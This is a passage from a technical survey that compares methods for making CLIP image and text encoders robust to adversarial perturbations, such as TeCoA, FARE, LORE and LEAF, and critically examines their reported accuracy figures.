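The method also relies on the original CLIP's map being accurate, and Yu and colleagues found that it sometimes highlights irrelevant parts of the image. Their 2026 version, Comp-TGA, computes a second map from a sentence such as "This is not a photo of a goldfish". It reverses this second map so that areas matching the negative sentence count as background, then combines it with the first. Yu and colleagues report that TGA-ZSR improves average robust accuracy over earlier methods by 9.58 points across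 16 datasets, and Comp-TGA by 11.95 points.

### The three methods under the same strong attack

Waseda and colleagues tested all three methods on ViT-B/16 encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet. They used AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 images from each dataset.

| Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | 16 other datasets, clean | 16 other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 63.3% | 32.8% | 43.3% | 21.8% |
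| PMG-AFT | 55.6% | 30.1% | 43.1% | 23.6% |
| TGA-ZSR | 83.4% | 31.1% | 51.1% | 10.3% |

PMG-AFT is still slightly more robust than TeCoA on the other datasets, but it no longer has higher clean accuracy. TGA-ZSR has the best clean accuracy but less than half of TeCoA's robustness on unseen datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the gains Yu and colleagues report. This may be because its added terms favour clean accuracy too strongly when training uses ImageNet and a budget of 4/255.

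Some of TGA-ZSR's results also look wrong. It scored 0.2% on unaltered EuroSAT images, where random guessing would give about 10% because there are ten classes. It scored 15.1% on Caltech101 but 83.9% on Caltech256, a similar set of object photos. These figures may come from a fault in the test or the training run, so the comparison is weaker evidence against TGA-ZSR than the averages suggest.

All three methods were much more robust on ImageNet than on the other datasets. FARE, which uses no labels, was about as robust as TeCoA on the other datasets (22.4%) but reached only 20.0% on ImageNet. In this test, class names improved robustness mainly on the classes used in training.

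Waseda and colleagues looked for the cause in the training attacks. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet images with TeCoA's loss and measured the images' similarity to text in CLIP's embedding space. Average similarity to the class name fell by 58%, from 0.285 to 0.120, while similarity to a detailed caption fell by 35%, from 0.313 to 0.203. Training on such images therefore focuses mainly on preserving information about the class name, and less on preserving the rest of what the photo shows.

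### Their role in 2026 research

Newer work criticises the class-name approach. *Robustifying Zero Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* (2025) argues that matching each attacked image separately to one fixed sentence misses what related images, such as altered copies of the same photo, have in common. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) questions whether comparing an image with a single hand-written sentence is a good way to create the training attacks.

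TeCoA and its successors remain standard baselines, and newer methods reuse parts of them. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) introduces AdvFLYP, which trains on images and captions from the web instead of class names. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), AdvFLYP combines PMG-AFT's matching of predictions with FARE's matching of features.

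Comparisons with these baselines depend on the settings used to train them. *AGFT* (2026) introduces another fine-tuning method and compares it with TeCoA, PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR. The paper uses the official settings for TeCoA but retunes PMG-AFT's learning rate, because PMG-AFT was developed on a dataset smaller than ImageNet. The retraining by Schlarmann and colleagues raised TeCoA's robust accuracy on ImageNet by 17 points without changing its loss, so a new method could beat the original TeCoA there by a wide margin through better settings alone. Better settings are less likely to explain a lead on unseen datasets, since the same retraining added no robustness on them.

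## Adversarial fine-tuning with captions, class hierarchies and web data

Training on class names mainly protects the information in those names. To protect more, several methods from 2025 and 2026 replace class names with captions, give each class several descriptions, add parent classes such as "mammal", or use the text encoder to determine which changes to an embedding matter most. In their developers' own tests, these methods score roughly two to five points higher in robust accuracy than PMG-AFT, which adds guidance from the original CLIP to TeCoA's class-name loss.

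### AdvFLYP and web captions

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* starts from a mismatch between class-name training and CLIP's own training. ImageNet has more than a thousand photos per class, and TeCoA pulls all of them towards the same sentence. CLIP instead learned from images that each came with their own caption. The paper's method, AdvFLYP, resumes CLIP's original training with attacked images:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\big(\{(x_i+\delta_i,\ t_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

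L<sub>CLIP</sub> is the contrastive loss from the first section, t<sub>i</sub> is the caption of image x<sub>i</sub>, and φ is the image encoder's weights. The text encoder stays frozen. PGD computes the perturbations for a whole batch together because the loss compares each caption with every image in the batch.

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so the researchers used a million random image-caption pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. The methods they compared used 1.2 million ImageNet images. They trained ViT-B/32 encoders with a perturbation budget of 1/255, measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, and averaged the results over 14 datasets.

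| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% | 16.6% | 2.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% | 17.0% | 2.3% |
| AdvFLYP, contrastive loss alone | 54.3% | 34.9% | 19.0% | 4.2% |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.8% | 37.7% | 20.4% | 4.0% |

The full version adds two kinds of penalty. The first matches predictions as PMG-AFT does, which alone raises robust accuracy at 1/255 to 37.4% but slightly lowers clean accuracy. The second keeps an attacked image's embedding close to both the unaltered image's embedding and the original CLIP's embedding of the attacked image. Used alone, the second raises clean accuracy to 57.5% but adds almost no robustness.

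Training the text encoder as well cut robust accuracy from 37.7% to 33.9%, probably because the captions then no longer gave the image encoder a fixed target.

### Whether the data or the loss makes the difference

AdvFLYP changes the images, the text and the loss at once, and two control experiments help separate their effects. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255. Every row includes PMG-AFT's matching of predictions.

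| Images | Text | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Class names | Classification (PMG-AFT) | 33.9% |
| ImageNet | Class names | Contrastive | 33.3% |
| ImageNet | Captions written by a model | Contrastive | 36.9% |
| Web | Original captions | Contrastive (AdvFLYP) | 37.7% |

The contrastive loss brings no gain with class names. However, this control puts the loss at somewhat of a disadvantage, because in a batch of 256 images from 1,000 classes, more than a fifth of the images share a class with another image, and the loss then treats a correct sentence as a wrong answer.

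For the other control, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, described every ImageNet photo in up to 50 words. These captions recovered about four fifths of AdvFLYP's lead over PMG-AFT without any web images, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving each image its own text. The last two rows also include embedding matching, but that added only 0.3 points of robustness to AdvFLYP.

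The choice of images still affects which datasets benefit. Captioned ImageNet gave better robustness on pets (65.0% compared with 59.9%), which makes sense because ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds. Web images gave better robustness on cars (24.6% compared with 19.3%) and scenes.

Web data may matter more for clean accuracy. Fine-tuning CLIP on 100,000 unattacked image-text pairs from the web kept its average accuracy at about 62%, whereas fine-tuning it on the same number of ImageNet images lowered it to 60.5%.

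A later comparison found less benefit from captions. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) trained all the methods on CC3M, a dataset of about three million web images with captions. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, AdvFLYP reached 29.0% robust accuracy over 16 datasets and PMG-AFT reached 32.5%, although AdvFLYP had higher clean accuracy. AdvFLYP's earlier lead may have come from its data, since it disappeared once PMG-AFT also had captions.

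But captions did not help most methods in that study. TeCoA's average robust accuracy was 30.2% after training on ImageNet class names and 25.9% after training on CC3M, and of the seven methods trained both ways, only PMG-AFT did better with CC3M. The average includes ImageNet and two of its variants, which favours training on ImageNet. CC3M's captions are also much shorter than the descriptions Qwen wrote, so the amount of detail in the text may matter too.

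### Detailed captions for ImageNet

Waseda and colleagues had already tried detailed captions in 2025. Their method, QT-AFT, targets the problem that attacks computed from a class name leave much of the other information in an image intact. A model called InternVL-2.5-8B writes a caption of about 50 words for each ImageNet photo, close to the most that CLIP's text encoder accepts. With f<sub>0</sub> for the original CLIP encoder and x′ for an attacked image, the loss for one image is

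$$\|f(x'_i)-f_0(x_i)\|_2^2\ -\ \lambda\,\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(x'_i),\,g(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(f(x'_i),\,g(t_j))/\tau}}$$

The left-hand term is FARE's loss. The right-hand term trains the encoder to pick the image's own caption from those in the batch, and λ is 10. The attack raises both terms, so it pushes the image away from its original embedding and from its caption.

The researchers tested QT-AFT the same way as TeCoA, PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR, using AutoAttack at 4/255 on ViT-B/16. The table gives averages over the 16 unseen datasets.

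| Loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| FARE's term alone | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| With class names | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| With captions | 51.6% | 25.8% |

Captions add 2.5 points of robustness over class names. On ImageNet itself, however, class names do better, with 26.9% against 19.6% for captions.

Waseda and colleagues also removed parts of the captions to find out which words matter. Without adjectives and adverbs, robust accuracy fell from 25.8% to 24.3%, which they take as evidence that describing colours, shapes and sizes helps. But captions with only nouns, which also lack adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%, so differences of a point or so may be noise. On a texture dataset whose classes have names like "striped", removing the nouns had a larger effect, raising robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%.

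The gain is less clear for the larger ViT-L/14. QT-AFT had the best clean accuracy there, but its average robust accuracy was 24.7%, below FARE's 25.5%. FARE's lead comes from one dataset, PCAM, which contains tissue images in two classes. FARE scored 48.0% on it both with and without an attack, as an encoder would if it gave every image the same answer. Without PCAM, QT-AFT's average is 0.8 points higher than FARE's.

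In the 2026 comparison with ViT-B/32 at 2/255, QT-AFT's lead over FARE was only half a point, and PMG-AFT was more robust than both.

### Class texts that are further apart or more varied

Training with captions requires a separate text for every image. It takes less work to keep one set of texts per class and improve it. Different class names can have very similar text embeddings, so an attack needs to move a photo's embedding only slightly to change its predicted class. Two methods from 2024, LAAT and TIMA, make this harder by spreading the class embeddings apart. TIMA also adjusts the margin between classes according to how similar their texts are. The drawback of spreading embeddings apart is that the similarity between related classes might be part of what lets robustness transfer to new ones.

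*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) examines training attacks that alter an image to lower its similarity to "A photo of a {label}". On photos of six kinds of animal, the attacks always lowered similarity to that sentence, but they lowered similarity to more detailed descriptions of the same animal for only 64.8% of the images. An encoder trained on such attacks may learn to resist changes that matter only for one wording.

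SAFT has a language model write several answers to "What does a {label} look like?" and keeps the five whose CLIP text embeddings are closest to that of the class name, which removes descriptions that are wrong or off-topic. The training attack lowers the image's average similarity to the five descriptions, and the encoder learns to keep that average high. SAFT also builds on TGA-ZSR's loss.

With ViT-B/32 trained on TinyImageNet at 1/255, SAFT averaged 35.4% accuracy on 15 unseen datasets under 100-step PGD, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR. Filtering the descriptions accounted for 1.7 points of that 3.9-point lead. Under AutoAttack, the lead shrank to 1.2 points (30.1% compared with 28.9%). After one epoch of training on the full ImageNet, PMG-AFT was more robust than SAFT but had about 8 points lower clean accuracy.

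### Groups of images and sentences

*Robustifying Zero Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* (2025) found that TeCoA protects altered copies of a photo less well than the photo itself, and that the gap widens as the budget grows. Its method matches groups of embeddings instead of single ones. One group contains a photo and its altered copies, and another contains the class sentence and 20 rewordings. The main directions in which a group's embeddings lie form a subspace, such as a line or a plane. If the columns of U and U′ are the main directions of two groups, the distance between the groups is

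$$\|UU^{\top}-U'U'^{\top}\|_F^2$$

For two lines at an angle θ, this equals 2 sin²θ, which is 0 when they coincide and 2 when they are perpendicular. Training moves the subspace of the images, attacked or not, towards that of the correct class and away from those of other classes and of negative sentences such as "This is not a photo of a lion".

Dong, Zhang and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, developed the method based on parent classes in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026). They showed that encoders trained on class names are easy to attack at the level of parent classes, for instance by making a photo of a horse look unlike "equine". Such attacks often change the prediction for the original class as well.

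For each ImageNet class, the method takes up to five levels of parent classes from WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. A single perturbation attacks all levels at once. The original class has a weight of 1 in the loss, and the weights of the parent classes fall in equal steps to 1/6 for the most general one. The method represents each parent class by the average embedding of images from its subclasses.

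The method also compares embeddings in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows rapidly towards the edge. This suits a class tree, which has few general classes and many specific ones. General classes belong near the centre and specific classes near the edge, where two classes can be arbitrarily far apart.

The table gives results for ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet at 1/255 and attacked with AutoAttack at the same budget. The averages for original classes cover 15 datasets, including ImageNet.

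| Training | Clean, original classes | Robust, original classes | Robust, parent classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6% | 37.6% | 47.2% |
| With parent classes in ordinary space | 53.2% | 38.2% | 55.4% |
| Full hyperbolic method | 62.1% | 42.7% | 57.1% |

Adding parent classes makes the encoder much more robust at recognising those parents but barely helps with the original classes. Dong and colleagues credit hyperbolic space for the rest of the gain. However, the full method also adds loss terms that control where image and text embeddings lie, and its robust accuracy without them is 40.6%. The method also trains the last layer of the text encoder, which TeCoA leaves frozen.

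In the same study, the subspace method reaches 61.7% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy, so the hierarchy adds only about half a point to the team's earlier result. The advantages also shrink at larger budgets. With training and testing at 4/255, robust accuracy is 14.7% for the hierarchical method, 14.1% for the subspace method and 13.0% for TeCoA.

### TRAG and the text encoder's responses

TRAG, introduced in the October 2026 comparison, keeps the class names but changes how training holds the encoder close to the original CLIP. FARE matches features, which penalises shifts of the embedding equally in every direction, including directions that hardly affect how well the embedding matches any text. PMG-AFT matches predictions, which protects only the directions that separate the texts on the training list.

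To find other important directions, TRAG measures how the text encoder's output moves when the numbers representing the words of a class name change slightly. Directions in which the output moves a lot probably correspond to differences in meaning, so TRAG penalises shifts along them more. With embeddings scaled to length 1, the penalty is

$$\Delta r^{\top} M_x\,\Delta r, \qquad \Delta r = f(x')-f_0(x)$$

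The matrix M<sub>x</sub> holds the weights of the directions. It combines one matrix for each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, giving more weight to names with higher similarity to the image under the original CLIP.

If embeddings had only two directions and the text encoder responded three times as strongly along one of them, feature matching would weight both directions at 1, while TRAG would weight them at 1.5 and 0.5. The penalty for a shift of 0.2 would then be 0.06 along the more sensitive direction and 0.02 along the other, compared with 0.04 along either under feature matching.

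With ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet at 2/255, TRAG reached 59.6% clean and 35.1% robust accuracy over 16 datasets. PMG-AFT reached 54.1% and 32.0%, and the most robust earlier method, AGFT, reached 56.4% and 33.6%. TRAG's lead over AGFT is largest on ImageNet, the training dataset, and averages 1.0 point on the other 15 datasets.

The text encoder's responses explain only part of TRAG's advantage over older methods. Replacing TRAG's penalty with plain feature matching, with the rest of the training unchanged, still gave 34.4% robust accuracy, which is higher than AGFT's. Assigning the matrices to the wrong class names gave 34.8%. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the rest of the training recipe. TRAG does take little extra time, since computing the matrices took six minutes and training took about as long as for TeCoA.

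### Which gains hold under AutoAttack

All six methods with reported figures improve on PMG-AFT under AutoAttack or part of it. The next table compares each method with the version of PMG-AFT from the same study. The studies used different datasets and training settings, so the gains cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Encoder | Training data | Budget | Gain in robust accuracy over PMG-AFT |
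|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFLYP | ViT-B/32 | 1 million web pairs | 1/255 | PGD 3.3 points, AutoAttack 3.9 |
| QT-AFT | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet with captions | 4/255 | AutoAttack 2.2 |
| SAFT | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | PGD 7.8, AutoAttack 3.4 |
| Subspaces | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 1/255 | PGD 4.2, AutoAttack 4.1 |
| Parent classes | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 1/255 | PGD 4.6, AutoAttack 4.6 |
| TRAG | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 2/255 | Two of AutoAttack's four attacks, 3.1 |

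SAFT's gain falls by more than half under AutoAttack, while the gains of AdvFLYP and the two methods from Dong's team hold up. Some further results were measured only with PGD, including the additional point gained by using five different class trees in the hierarchical method, and SAFT's ten-point lead over FARE with ViT-L/14. That lead looks unreliable, because SAFT's accuracy on three of the datasets is identical to two decimal places with and without the attack.

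Results also differ between studies for TGA-ZSR, whose loss SAFT uses. In the AdvFLYP tests, TGA-ZSR kept 37.9% accuracy under PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. In the SAFT tests, it kept 28.9% under AutoAttack at the same budget after training on TinyImageNet. In the TRAG tests, where it was trained on ImageNet as in the AdvFLYP tests, it kept 37.7% under two of AutoAttack's attacks. The near-zero figure could come from a fault in the AdvFLYP tests or from a weakness in TGA-ZSR that appears only with certain training settings.

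## Adversarial fine-tuning without labels or text

TeCoA, PMG-AFT and the caption-based methods all use text to determine which parts of an embedding to protect. FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), which Schlarmann and colleagues presented at ICML 2024, needs only images. It trains the encoder to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the unaltered image. Systems built for the original CLIP should then work with the robust encoder without retraining.

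### Two problems with TeCoA's loss

One of Schlarmann and colleagues' two objections to TeCoA is that its loss ignores any text outside the list of training classes, so the match between images and other text can get worse. With ViT-L/14 trained at 2/255, for example, TeCoA's clean accuracy on a dataset of car models was 50.1%, compared with 77.9% for the original CLIP and 70.5% for FARE.

The other objection is that cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. The cat photo in the first section's example has the embedding (0.7, 0.6, 0.2). If training doubled this to (1.4, 1.2, 0.4), its cosine with every text would stay the same, and so would TeCoA's loss. But a system that uses the vector itself would receive numbers twice as large. Length itself also seems to matter, since *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) reports that it carries information about meaning, even though CLIP's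 training loss doesn't depend on it.

The point about length applies only indirectly to LLaVA, which uses patch tokens from the encoder's second-to-last layer rather than the final embedding. But TeCoA's loss does not limit changes to those tokens either, so training can alter them in ways the language model was not trained to handle. Retraining the connector could correct for this, but FARE is designed to make that unnecessary.

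### The FARE loss and one training step

Let f be the encoder in training and f<sub>0</sub> a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder. For an image x, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|f(z)-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

This is the squared distance between the original embedding and the worst embedding an attacker can produce within the budget. One training step works as follows:

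1. Take a batch of images, without labels, and compute their embeddings with the frozen encoder. These are the targets.
2. Run PGD on the encoder in training to push each image's embedding as far as possible from its target.
3. Compute the squared distance between each attacked image's embedding and its target.
4. Update the weights of the encoder in training to reduce the average distance.

As in VEAttack, PGD has to begin from a slightly noisy copy of each image, because the two encoders are identical at the start of training.

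In the cat example, the attack moves the embedding to (0.6, 0.7, 0.2), which gives a loss of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Doubling the length of the original embedding, which TeCoA's loss would not penalise, gives 0.89. The loss also covers unaltered images. An attacker may change nothing, so the worst-case distance is at least the distance for the unaltered image.

Schlarmann and colleagues compute the loss on the class token alone, although LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the patch tokens. In early experiments, including all tokens in the loss took more memory and compute but did not improve results with vision-language models. Any protection of the patch tokens therefore comes indirectly, from training the layers they share with the class token.

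The researchers fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on ImageNet for two epochs, with ten PGD steps per image and batches of 128. They trained one version at 2/255, called FARE², and one at 4/255, called FARE⁴, and named their TeCoA encoders the same way. They estimated that fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. A rough count gives a similar figure, since two epochs of 1.28 million images with eleven passes each come to about 28 million passes, while CLIP's training used 32 epochs of 400 million images, or 12.8 billion passes.

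They chose the learning rate in tests on the smaller ViT-B/32. A rate ten times higher raised ImageNet accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but lowered clean accuracy on 13 other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. They kept the lower rate because they wanted an encoder that works well on many tasks. Measuring distance by summing absolute differences instead of squared ones gave almost the same results.

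### What the theorem guarantees

FARE's loss contains no text, so it may not be obvious why the encoder should still match images with text. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small change in the image embedding can cause only a small change in its cosine similarity with any text t:

$$\big|\cos(f(x),g(t))-\cos(f_0(x),g(t))\big|\ \le\ \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|f(x)\|_2}\right)\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2$$

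The proof scales both image embeddings to length 1. Their cosines with a text embedding can differ by at most the distance between these scaled vectors. That distance is at most twice the original distance divided by either embedding's length. The factor of two comes from bounding the shift itself and the change in length separately.

The researchers measured how far the embeddings move from the original CLIP embedding, using squared distance on 500 ImageNet images. The attack used 100 steps of APGD at 4/255.

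| Encoder | Mean squared distance, unaltered images | Mean squared distance, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA² | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE² | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 47.6 | 81.9 |

The square root of 32.7 is about 5.7, so for a typical image the theorem limits the change in cosine for FARE² to about 11.4 divided by the embedding's length. For TeCoA², the limit is about 30.8 divided by the length.

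Schlarmann and colleagues do not report a typical embedding length, but their measurements imply a rough minimum. The attack moves the original CLIP's embedding by about 30 (the square root of 903.8), and two vectors can be that far apart only if at least one has a length of 15 or more. At a length of 15, the limit on the difference between cosines is 0.76 for FARE² and 2.05 for TeCoA². The TeCoA² limit is useless because two cosines can never differ by more than 2.

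Even the limit for FARE² is probably too loose to guarantee that an image keeps its label. One label's cosine may fall while another's rises, so the best label is guaranteed to stay on top only if its lead is more than twice the limit. In the ImageBind tests by Zhang and colleagues, the correct label led a random wrong one by 0.20 on average. A lead of that size would meet this condition only if embeddings had a length above about 114, and the lead over the closest wrong label is usually much smaller. The distances are also averages, so some embeddings move further.

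The theorem therefore gives a reason to keep embeddings close to the originals, but only tests can measure how well this preserves accuracy. With ViT-B/32 trained at 1/255, FARE reached 60.5% clean accuracy on unseen datasets, 7.4 points more than the retrained TeCoA. The two were almost equally robust to attacks at 1/255, but at 4/255 FARE's accuracy fell to 2.9%, well below TeCoA's.

FARE's distances in the table are smaller, as expected, because its training minimises this quantity. TeCoA's embeddings are already far from the originals before any attack, and the attack adds relatively little distance. TeCoA's main problem in other systems may therefore be the shift caused by its training rather than instability under attack.

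### Sim-CLIP and paired views

In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) replaced FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity. They argue that distances become nearly uniform in high-dimensional spaces, and that squared distance favours pixel-level detail over meaning. Neither argument is convincing, because FARE compares embeddings rather than pixels, and the two measures differ only in how they treat vector length. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos.

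Sim-CLIP passes an unaltered image and its attacked version through the same encoder, which gives two embeddings, r and r′. Training then makes them point in the same direction. The loss includes no frozen copy of CLIP, so an encoder could minimise it by giving every image the same embedding, a failure known as collapse. Earlier methods avoid collapse with large batches or a second, slowly changing encoder. Sim-CLIP uses a stop-gradient, written sg, which treats one embedding as a constant while training adjusts the other:

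$$L=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(r',\mathrm{sg}(r))+\cos(r,\mathrm{sg}(r'))\big]$$

In this form, the stop-gradient only halves the gradient of the plain loss −cos(r′, r), because the first term supplies the gradient through r′ and the second the gradient through r. The formula therefore does not really protect against collapse. Sim-CLIP may avoid collapse because training starts from CLIP and lasts only two epochs. Like TeCoA's loss, this one does not constrain the length of embeddings. It also does not keep them close to the original CLIP embeddings that a language model was trained on.

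Hossain and Imteaj report that Sim-CLIP does better than FARE on most tests. When the encoders were trained and attacked at 4/255, LLaVA-1.5 scored 90.3 on COCO captioning with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE. However, Schlarmann and colleagues measured only 40.9 for FARE at the same perturbation limit, so the attack in the Sim-CLIP tests was probably much weaker.

The evidence from zero-shot classification is also modest. Hossain and Imteaj report that Sim-CLIP leads earlier robust encoders by an average of 3.4 points at 2/255. At 4/255, their figures for six datasets average 24.4% for Sim-CLIP and 24.0% for FARE. In 100 targeted attacks on LLaVA with each encoder trained at 2/255, one succeeded against Sim-CLIP and three against FARE, a difference that could be due to chance.

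It is also unclear whether the training avoided labels entirely. The researchers say they discarded ImageNet's labels, but their formula for the training attack uses the true label.

### LORE and a limit on clean drift

FARE has no separate control over how far the embeddings of unaltered images may drift. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that this matters most at large training budgets, where clean accuracy drops sharply early in training. They first tried adding a penalty on clean drift with a fixed weight, but gains in robustness still cost a lot of clean accuracy. LORE instead minimises FARE's loss subject to a limit for each image:

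$$\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2^2\ \le\ \rho\,\|f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

With ρ set to 0.1, as in most of the ViT-B/32 experiments, an unaltered image's embedding may move by at most √0.1, or about 32%, of its original length.

LORE enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while embeddings exceed the limit and falls when they are within it. A small two-layer network computes a separate weight for each image from its original CLIP embedding. A single weight shared by all images limits only the average drift, and it gave lower robust accuracy. For each batch, PGD attacks the images, and training updates the encoder five times and then the small network once.

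The limit is relative to length, so it bounds the change in cosine similarity without assuming a typical length. The cosine with any text can change by at most 2√ρ, or 0.63 when ρ is 0.1. That bound is still too loose to guarantee that the label stays the same. Protecting a lead of 0.20 would require ρ below 0.0025, a limit forty times stricter. The limit also holds only approximately, so some images may exceed it.

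The table gives average results for ViT-B/32 encoders on 13 datasets not used in training. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack's two APGD attacks at 4/255.

| Training budget | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, robust | LORE, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% | 57.0% | 9.4% | 10.8% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 18.2% | 22.5% |
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 41.2% | 18.0% | 24.2% |

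LORE's advantage over FARE grows with the perturbation budget used in training, as its design would suggest. But at 4/255, much of that advantage depends on a weak baseline. Khodabandeh and colleagues retrained FARE, and their version does worse than the one Schlarmann and colleagues trained on the same type of encoder. The earlier version reached 48.6% clean and 21.9% robust accuracy. Against those figures, LORE's lead shrinks from 5.5 to 1.6 points on unaltered images and from 4.3 to 0.6 points under attack.

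Some of LORE's remaining lead may come from its extra weight updates. It updates the encoder five times for each attacked batch, and the researchers found that accuracy improved as they raised this number from one. The case for limiting drift is therefore strongest at 8/255, where a somewhat better FARE baseline would not easily close the gap.

Because these losses need no text, they also work on image encoders that have no paired text encoder. Khodabandeh and colleagues applied FARE and LORE to DINOv2, which is trained on images alone, and tested the resulting encoders on ImageNet with a fixed classification layer. For the ViT-B/14 version trained at 8/255, LORE reached 80.5% accuracy on clean images and 21.8% under attack at 8/255, while FARE reached 69.4% and 16.0%.

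### RLBind's objection

Lu (2025) objects in *RLBind* that FARE compares images only with other images, not with text or other types of data. The concern is greatest for encoders such as LanguageBind, which relates video, sound and thermal images to a shared text encoder.

FARE's theorem answers this objection only to the extent that image embeddings stay in place. It holds for any vector in the shared space, so an image embedding that doesn't move keeps its match with everything else. In practice, embeddings do move. When Lu applied FARE at 2/255 to LanguageBind's encoders, clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 88.3% for sound and from 81.7% to 68.6% for thermal images.

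RLBind's remedy is a second stage of training after FARE. This stage scores how well an unaltered input and its attacked version each match the text embedding of every class, and penalises differences between the two sets of scores. It also adds a classification loss for each version of the input. Because the second stage uses both text and labels, only the first is label-free.

On ImageNet photos, the second stage raised clean accuracy from 70.6% to 75.4% and robust accuracy at 2/255 from 42.5% to 56.8%. The two classification losses alone raised them to 74.8% and 56.1%, so most of the gain comes from training with labels on the dataset used for testing, where TeCoA also has an advantage over FARE. The comparison of score lists, which addresses Lu's objection, added only 0.6 and 0.7 percentage points.

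The other results are less reliable because Lu sampled only ten examples per class for the second stage. For thermal images, accuracy was exactly 90.00% without an attack and under attacks of 2/255 and 4/255, which suggests a very small test set or a model whose output hardly depends on the image.

### LEAF and the text encoder

An attacker can also alter text, for instance by adding a typo to a search query. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied FARE's idea to CLIP's text encoder. Their method, LEAF, appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. With g for the text encoder in training, g<sub>0</sub> for the original and s for a sentence, the loss is

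$$\max_{d(s,s')\le k}\ \|g(s')-g_0(s)\|_2^2$$

The distance d is the number of characters an attacker has to insert, delete or replace to turn s into s′. LEAF trains with k = 1, so each attack changes one character.

PGD cannot choose characters, because they do not vary continuously as pixel values do. LEAF instead tries inserting a space at 50 random positions in the sentence and keeps the position where the space moves the embedding most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the embedding most. This takes 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences, compared with 15.2 seconds for the fastest version of Charmer, an earlier attack. Training with either attack produced almost equally robust encoders.

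Editing a single character can change a sentence's meaning, for example by turning "cat" into "car". An encoder trained to ignore such edits would confuse the two words. LEAF therefore rejects any edit that creates a new English word. Without this rule, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photos fell to 65.5%, from 74.7% with FARE alone.

LEAF and FARE can train their encoders separately because each keeps its encoder close to the original CLIP, whose image and text encoders already match. The table shows results for combining the two trained encoders in ViT-L/14. The AG-News task is to sort news articles by topic, and its attack changes one character. The ImageNet attack has a budget of 2/255.

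| Robust encoders | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Each encoder protects against attacks on its own type of input but gives little or no protection against attacks on the other type. Using both lowers clean ImageNet accuracy by 3.8 points compared with the original CLIP.

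The robust encoders also improve image search when queries are attacked. When an attacker changed two characters of a query to make it resemble an unrelated text, the original ViT-L/14 ranked the right COCO image first for 30.7% of queries, and the robust pair did so for 40.2%. Without an attack, the original scored 49.1% and the robust pair almost the same, 48.7%. The robust text encoders also work in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL without retraining it. When the text was attacked, the generated images matched the original captions better with the robust encoders than with the ordinary ones.

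Text is easier to reconstruct from robust embeddings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues recovered 46.4% of the words in captions from the robust ViT-L/14's embeddings, compared with 34.4% from the original's. They present this as a gain in interpretability, but it could also be a privacy risk for a company that stores embeddings of private text. They did not test whether attacks that alter an image and its text together might still succeed against a pair of encoders trained separately.

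## Putting a robust encoder into a vision-language model

Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether FARE can replace CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo without retraining. They swapped each model's CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder for a TeCoA or FARE encoder and left the connector and language model unchanged.

### The attack pipeline

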